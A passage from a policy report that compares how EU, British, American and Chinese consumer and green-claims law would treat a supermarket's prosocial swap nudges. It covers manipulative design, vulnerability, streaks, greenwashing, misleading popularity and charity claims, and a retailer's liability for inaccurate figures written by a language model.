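The DFA's Article 5(3) changes the test for vulnerability. The UCPD refers to "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". The proposal replaces infirmity with disability, keeps age and credulity, and adds personal misfortunes and other circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues see this as recognizing that people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances, not only because they belong to a group.

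Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at EDRi, is more critical, arguing that vulnerability online depends on the situation and that exhaustion, loneliness or money worries may change how someone responds to pressure. Her examples show how much depends on the words "such gravity". A recent bereavement would presumably be grave enough, but being tired at ten in the evening would not, even if the supermarket deliberately timed its offers for then.

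According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 12 bans targeted ads that use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, and ads based on profiling where the business knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a broader ban on personalised ads that exploit vulnerabilities, but Article 12 doesn't contain one. It therefore wouldn't cover the loop that learns who gives in to guilt either, provided the loop used only records of which messages people had accepted.

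The same article could restrict a supermarket's well-meant suggestions. If an offer to swap one product for another counts as an ad, the supermarket might break the rule by mentioning cholesterol to someone whose purchases suggest heart trouble, or even by inferring that a shopper is Muslim in order to avoid offering them pork mince. Letting shoppers enter preferences such as "no pork" themselves would be a safer way to achieve the same thing.

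Article 13 restricts personalised prices based on profiling only if they are likely to harm someone the business knows to be a minor or vulnerable. A personal discount on lentils, for example, seems unlikely to be restricted.

### Streaks and off switches

Article 17 would require companies to let people turn off features that encourage compulsive use, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and streaks. Most swap offers don't encourage compulsive use, but a supermarket that congratulated shoppers on their sixth meat-free week in a row would be using a streak. It might have to let shoppers turn that feature off, depending on whether it could foresee that people would use the site compulsively.

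Domínguez de Olazábal objects that an off switch leaves the work to users. The Commission considered making companies disable these features by default, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models. In its consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action wanted the features to be off unless consumers chose them. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made the choice so tedious that people blamed the law. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, also warns that one of the rules could become the new cookie banner.

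The experiments on defaults support the worry, because most people keep whatever setting they are given. For the same reason, a supermarket that had to keep all swap offers turned off until shoppers asked for them would probably reach mostly people who already wanted to eat less beef.

### Where the proposal stands

In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, the European consumer organisation BEUC backs the DFA because it would bring clearer limits. In *Digitalregeln*, a collection of researchers' reactions by Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), the law professor Christoph Busch calls the DFA the biggest reform of consumer law in 20 years and thinks it fits well with existing rules. The Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time.

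Critics object to the Digital Fairness Act for different reasons. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, thinks it is too lenient on addictive design and personalised advertising. Bitkom (2026), a German industry association, complains of extra bureaucracy and wants authorities to enforce existing laws.

Bitkom's objection has some merit because the UCPD already forbids many dark patterns. But Domínguez de Olazábal replies that the practices still spread because regulators had to go through a complicated assessment each time to establish unfairness. A blacklist removes that step. It is least useful for the central questions of this report, such as when a guilt appeal becomes manipulation, because those are hard to put on a list.

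The proposal also overlaps with the DSA. Goodwin (2025), a law firm, had already warned that EU acts describe dark patterns with different verbs, such as "deceive", "subvert" and "distort", and that two authorities might pursue the same conduct. The proposal could instead leave some conduct covered by neither act. The DSA's Article 25 leaves out practices that the UCPD covers, and the Commission's text would replace references to the UCPD with references to the DFA. Busch and colleagues report that the DFA gives way to the DSA where the two overlap. If read literally, each act would therefore leave a marketplace's swap prompt to the other. The Parliament and Council will presumably want to fix this.

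The DFA is still a proposal that the Parliament and Council have to negotiate, so it does not yet bind supermarkets. As drafted, it would apply 12 months after entering into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog calls short given how many websites would need redesigning. Busch and colleagues cite a timetable under which all of it would be in effect by 2030 at the latest.

### The United States, Britain and China

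American federal law relies mainly on section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which long predates websites and bans unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

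The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long held that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so the £26 lost by each of 100,000 shoppers would be more likely to count as sufficient harm under its standard than under the EU's AI Act. But the FTC also says that emotional harm alone will not usually make a practice unfair, so a guilt appeal is hard to challenge.

The Federal Trade Commission's large cases involve money that people didn't mean to spend. Epic Games agreed to pay $245 million over button layouts that led *Fortnite* players to make accidental purchases. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had signed people up to its Prime subscription without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. The settlement requires a clear button for declining Prime, which Amazon may no longer label "No, I don't want Free Shipping." A supermarket whose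 decline button said "No, I don't care about the planet" would be using the same trick, but it would probably face much less trouble because no subscription is involved.

If our supermarket, which prices its mince in pounds, sells only in the United Kingdom, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 applies to it instead of the EU's acts. The British rules came from the UCPD and still resemble it, with a blacklist and bans on misleading and aggressive practices. The Competition and Markets Authority can now decide cases itself and fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In November 2025 it opened its first cases under these powers, against eight companies, over practices such as hidden fees and automatic enrolment in optional extras.

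The British act defines vulnerability more broadly than the DFA. It includes people who are vulnerable because of "the circumstances they are in" and sets no threshold for how serious those circumstances must be. A regulator could argue that this applies when a supermarket targets shoppers when they are exhausted.

China has had rules specifically for recommendation algorithms in force since March 2022. Companies must tell users when they use one and publish its basic principles, purpose and main workings. They must let users turn off recommendations based on personal characteristics, and they may not use algorithms that encourage addiction or excessive spending. The right to turn off these recommendations applies whatever the platform's size, unlike the similar right in the DSA's Article 38. A Chinese supermarket that used a recommendation algorithm to choose its swap offers would have to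 explain more to its customers than a European one.

### Good intentions as a defence

None of the European acts makes an exception for manipulation that helps the climate. The AI Act comes closest to recognising a good purpose, since its recitals protect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy, that follows medical standards, but they contain nothing similar for the environment. A design can breach Article 25 of the DSA without benefiting the platform at the user's expense, although recital 67 criticises designs that do, which might make a prosocial design look less suspicious.

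Purpose can also matter under the UCPD, because the directive covers only conduct connected with selling or supplying products. It would generally not cover a health ministry whose website recommended lentils instead of beef, if the ministry sold neither. A supermarket that made the same recommendation would be covered, even if it lost money on every tin of lentils it sold.

The American test for unfairness is unusual because it weighs benefits against harm. A supermarket that recommends lower-emission swaps could argue that cutting emissions benefits consumers, who live in the same climate as everyone else. This argument is weakened by the fact that the benefit of each swap is spread across the world, while the harm falls on one American shopper. The argument also can't justify a false statement, because the law doesn't weigh benefits against harm when it assesses deception.

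Chinese law requires some prosocial steering. The 2022 rules direct companies to promote "mainstream values" and to use algorithms for good, and a 2021 law against food waste requires meal-delivery platforms to remind customers prominently not to order too much. Because a legislature mandated that reminder, the platform has a public authority for its nudge that a supermarket promoting lentils on its own initiative lacks. But the duty to promote mainstream values applies the same power to whatever the government wants people to read and believe, and a user who disagrees has little say in choosing the cause.

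## Laws on environmental and social claims

A swap prompt that puts no pressure on anyone can still break the law if its claim is false. Most prosocial nudges depend on a factual claim. For example, a supermarket may claim that plant mince is greener than beef, that most shoppers choose it, or that buying it raises money for an animal sanctuary. In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) covers all of these claims, and stricter rules on environmental claims began to apply on 27 September 2026.

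### The new EU rules on green claims

*Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) adds several kinds of green claim to the UCPD's blacklist, so a regulator doesn't have to show that such a claim affected anyone's decision. EEB's *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*, a statement from a network of environmental campaign groups, cites figures that three in four products in the EU carry a green claim and that over half of these claims are vague, misleading or unfounded. The first figure comes from research on non-food products, so the share may be different for groceries.

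| Blacklisted claim | Example | What could make it legal |
|---|---|---|
| A generic environmental claim | "Eco-friendly mince" | A clear explanation beside it, or an official ecolabel |
| A claim about a product's emissions that relies on offsets | "Carbon-neutral mince", because the supermarket pays for tree planting | Evidence from the product's own life cycle |
| A sustainability label with no certification or public authority behind it | A green leaf badge that the supermarket designed | Independent certification |
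| A claim about a whole product that is true of only part of it | "Made with recycled material" on coffee, when only the jar is recycled | Naming the jar |

The directive's examples of generic claims include "green", "climate friendly" and "gentle on the environment". A company can use such phrases if it can demonstrate "recognised excellent environmental performance". To do this, it must meet the standards of the EU Ecolabel or an officially recognised national equivalent, or reach the top level under another EU law, such as an A for energy efficiency. This doesn't help sellers of mince much, because the EU Ecolabel has no criteria for food.

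Organic food is an exception. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026), a non-binding guide to the directive, confirms that food meeting the EU's organic rules can still be described with terms such as "bio" and "eco". A supermarket could therefore put "eco" on organic beef mince but not on ordinary tinned lentils, even though the lentils have a far smaller carbon footprint.

For most products it is easier to be specific. A company can replace the generic claim "climate-friendly packaging" with the specific statement that the factory used only renewable energy to make the packaging. The explanation has to be prominent and in the same place as the claim. If there isn't room for it, the Commission's guidance is that the company should generally drop the claim, so a lack of space in a swap prompt doesn't excuse a supermarket from giving the explanation.

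Specific claims may prompt almost as many swaps as vague ones. In the clothing experiment, describing the savings in CO₂ and water did about as well as promoting "a GREEN choice", although labels may have contributed to this result. Using the phrase "a GREEN choice" would now be risky in a real EU shop.

The offset ban applies even if the trees absorb as much carbon as the mince emits. The directive's reasoning is that paying for cuts elsewhere is not equivalent to cutting a product's own emissions, and that the claim may lead people to think the product has no impact. Weaker phrases such as "reduced climate impact" are also banned if they rely on offsets. The supermarket can still advertise that it pays for tree planting, as long as it doesn't mislead people about what that achieves.

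### Badges, grades and comparisons

The rule on sustainability labels could apply to some of the nudges researchers have tested. A sustainability label is any voluntary trust mark, quality mark or equivalent that promotes a product, process or business by its environmental or social characteristics. The A-to-F climate grades in the American swap trial and the green badge in the coffee and hotel experiment might qualify. Nutrition labels such as Nutri-Score come under a separate exception.

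A supermarket might need a certification scheme to use its own climate grades in the EU. The scheme would need published rules and be open to every company that meets them. The supermarket could own the scheme, but an independent organisation would have to monitor compliance. A plain figure such as "1 kg of CO₂" looks much less like a trust mark and is probably safer.

The directive also regulates services that compare products by their environmental or social characteristics. A company that gives shoppers such a comparison must explain its method, identify the products and their suppliers, and describe how it keeps the information up to date. The compared products should serve the same function, and the company should use the same method and assumptions for each.

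A swap offer with two carbon figures probably counts as such a service, and a search page labelled "Sorted by carbon footprint" might too. A supermarket that used the same ranking without telling anyone could argue that it had given shoppers no comparison to explain. If so, supermarkets that disclosed the ranking would have more paperwork than those that didn't.

### Late governments and an abandoned proposal

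*What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law* (Clancy, 2026) confirms that the directive took effect on 27 September. Products already on the shelves had no grace period, but companies can cover old claims with stickers or add information at the point of sale. An online supermarket can change its text in minutes, but it should also check its product photos, which may show old packaging.

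National governments had until 27 March 2026 to write the directive into their own law. European Outdoor Group's *Commission opens infringement procedures over incomplete transposition of the Empowering Consumers Directive* reports that the Commission took action against 20 of the 27 member states for missing the deadline. Ireland's regulations were due to start on time, according to Ibec's *EU regulations on green transition come into force in September* (2026).

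A regulator can't enforce the new rules directly against a shop until the government has passed them into national law, because directives bind governments. The regulator can still use the UCPD's older ban on misleading claims. In June 2024, for example, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against the sweet maker Katjes for advertising its production as climate neutral without explaining in the advertisement that it relied on offsets.

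In 2023 the Commission proposed a second law, the Green Claims Directive, which would have required companies to have most explicit green claims independently verified before publishing them. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), published on 4 November, proposes withdrawing draft laws that lack support in the Parliament and Council. WKÖ (2026), the Austrian chamber of commerce, lists the Green Claims proposal among these and welcomes the end of what it sees as an enormous extra burden on shops. HV (2026), an Austrian retail association, more cautiously calls the withdrawal "planned".

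E&E News' *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* says of the EU's two-part system that "only half of it survived." Companies can publish a green claim without prior approval but may have to defend it later. This makes it easier to use messages written by a language model, but also easier for false claims to reach shoppers.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act (DFA) would keep the UCPD's blacklist, so the new bans should remain. Because the DFA would be a regulation, slow national parliaments could no longer delay the bans.

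### The United States and Britain

American companies use the Green Guides, in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains how it applies the general ban on deception to environmental claims. The guides are not law themselves. *It Isn't Easy Being Green* (Greenbaum, 2026) notes that the FTC last updated them in 2012 and that a review it began in 2022 has stalled. *What's Next for the Green Guides* (Mon and Rogers, 2025) reports that Melissa Holyoak, then an FTC commissioner, wanted any update to account for technological progress since 2012. National Law Review's *Earth Day Reminder* (2026) confirms that the 2012 version remains the FTC's framework for now.

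The guides advise against unqualified claims such as "eco-friendly", because people take them to mean so many things that companies can rarely back up every meaning. They are more lenient than the EU on offsets. A company can cite offsets if it has reliable evidence and discloses any emissions cuts that won't happen for two years or more. Some states are stricter than the FTC on particular words. Greenbaum's examples are "recyclable" in California and "compostable" in Colorado.

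Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published its Green Claims Code in 2021. Under the code, a claim should be accurate and clear, include the important facts, make only fair comparisons, reflect the product's whole life cycle and be backed by evidence. The code is guidance, but a claim that doesn't follow it may break consumer law, and the CMA can now fine companies directly for breaking that law. The British blacklist, as Parliament passed it in 2024, has no entries on generic claims or offsets, so the CMA would have to show that such a claim was misleading.

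In March 2024, before it had those fining powers, the CMA got the fashion retailers ASOS, Boohoo and George at Asda to agree to use specific terms such as "recycled" instead of vague ones such as "eco", and to make sure that their search filters showed only products that met the description. A supermarket with a "lower carbon" filter would be wise to do the same. A British supermarket that sells to shoppers in the EU has to follow the EU's rules there, and Wong (2026), in *EmpCo*, urges British businesses to take note of them.

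### False claims about shoppers and donations

Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), a true statement can still be misleading if its presentation deceives the average consumer and is likely to change what they decide. A norm message could do this by counting only a group that makes the product look popular. If a shop labels plant mince "Most shoppers who viewed this bought it", a regulator could argue that the message misleads shoppers about how popular the product is.

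An invented norm, such as a false claim about what most customers buy, is easier to condemn, but it is a little awkward to fit under the law. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) lists the subjects on which a company must not mislead people, and the list doesn't name popularity. A regulator could treat popularity as a characteristic of the product or rely on the directive's general ban on unfair practices. Fake customer reviews are simpler to challenge because the directive's blacklist bans them.

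The closest British precedent is a 2019 settlement in which six hotel-booking sites, including Booking.com and Expedia, promised the CMA not to give a false impression of a hotel's popularity. If they told a customer that other people were looking at the same hotel, they had to make clear that those people might want different dates. The supermarket could give a similar false impression by counting people who bought plant mince for burgers in a message about bolognese.

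Claims about good causes fall under the same ban on misleading statements. The 2024 directive adds social characteristics to the UCPD's list. Its examples include working conditions, animal welfare and contributions to social initiatives. The list already included a company's commitments and its motives for a commercial practice. A supermarket that wrote "We're suggesting this to help the planet" could therefore break the ban if it had picked the product for its profit margin.

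In England and Wales, charity law also requires a business that tells customers their purchase will benefit a charity to name the charity and state how much it will receive. "Buying this helps rescued cows" is too vague. A message that names the sanctuary and says it receives 10p from every pack would be a good start. If the supermarket has capped its donation at £10,000, the software has to stop showing that message once 100,000 packs have been sold.

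In the best-known American case about money for a cause, the FTC and all 50 states accused Cancer Fund of America and three related charities of deceiving donors. They alleged in 2015 that the charities had raised more than $187 million by saying the money would help cancer patients, but spent most of it on the people running the charities and on fundraisers. The case ended in settlements that closed the charities. A supermarket that kept the 10p would be deceiving people in the same way, on a smaller scale.

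### Who answers for an invented figure?

Suppose a language model writes that plant mince saves 12 kg of CO₂ when the supermarket's own data shows 9 kg. The supermarket is responsible, because it uses the message to sell its products. It may be able to recover money from the model's supplier, depending on their contract, but that is no defence against a consumer regulator.

Taking care may not be a defence either. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice considered a travel agency that had advertised certain hotels as available only through itself. The hotels had promised this but broke their promise. The court ruled that such a false statement can be misleading even if the company was careful. A supermarket that had tested its model thoroughly would be in a similar position, though a regulator might take the testing into account when setting a fine.

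In a similar 2024 decision, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on the airline's website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision, on a small claim under Canadian law, doesn't bind European courts, but they seem unlikely to be more sympathetic to that argument.

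A supermarket would make many false claims even at a low error rate, because it produces so many explanations. In the coffee and hotel experiment, 790 explanations contained 6 unsupported green claims. At that rate, a million explanations would contain about 7,600 such claims.

The supermarket also needs to be able to prove the claims that are true. Under the UCPD, courts and regulators can demand evidence for a factual claim and treat it as false if the company can't supply enough. American law requires a reasonable basis before the company makes the claim, so looking for evidence after a complaint is too late. For generated messages, the supermarket should keep:

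- the exact wording, when it appeared and which products it compared
- the source, date and calculation behind every footprint figure
- the sales data behind every norm message, including which shoppers it counted and over what period
- the agreement with any charity and proof of the payments
- the model version and the instructions it received.

Records alone won't stop false claims. A safer design would let the model write the sentence but have ordinary software insert the figures from a checked database. Another check could block any message containing an extra number, an unapproved environmental phrase or a claim about other shoppers that the sales data doesn't support. The supermarket's messages would vary less, but it doesn't need many ways to compare two packs of mince.

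### Rewriting "the kinder choice for the planet"

Suppose the model suggests "the kinder choice for the planet" as a caption for plant mince. In the EU this is almost certainly a generic claim, since it means much the same as "gentle on the environment". Shoppers can't tell from the caption what the mince is kinder than, or whether the benefit concerns carbon, water or wildlife. They may also take "kinder" to mean better treatment of animals, which would need its own evidence.

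In 2022 the Advertising Standards Authority, which regulates British advertising, ruled against advertisements by the supermarket Tesco for its Plant Chef range. The advertisements suggested that a small swap from meat could make a difference to the planet. The regulator accepted that eating more plants can reduce a person's environmental impact. But Tesco had no evidence about the products' full life cycle, and a processed plant burger doesn't necessarily have a lower impact than meat just because plants generally do.

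Our supermarket therefore needs figures for the actual products. Suppose life-cycle studies using the same method estimate emissions at 0.8 to 2 kg of CO₂ equivalent per 500 g pack for the plant mince and 6 to 14 kg for the supermarket's own-brand beef mince. In the least favourable comparison, 2 kg against 6 kg, the plant mince's emissions are two-thirds lower, so a claim of "at least 60% lower" leaves a little room for error.

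The supermarket should also be careful about what the percentage refers to. "More than halves the carbon footprint of your bolognese" includes the pasta, sauce and cheese. If they add x kg, the least favourable totals are 2 + x kg for the plant version and 6 + x kg for the beef one. The first is less than half of the second only if x is below 2, so a large serving of parmesan could make the claim false. The supermarket can avoid this problem by comparing only the packs.

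The caption could become "From farm to shop, this plant mince has at least 60% lower greenhouse gas emissions than our own-brand beef mince, pack for pack." A link beside it could lead to the suppliers, the method and the date of the figures. The caption should appear only when the shopper has chosen the own-brand beef mince, since another brand may have a different footprint. For lentils, the supermarket would have to compare portions, because a tin makes fewer servings than a pack of mince.

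The new caption is less catchy, and no experiment has tested whether it would persuade as many people. The supermarket could add a reason that is also true, such as "Much of the difference comes from the methane that cattle produce."
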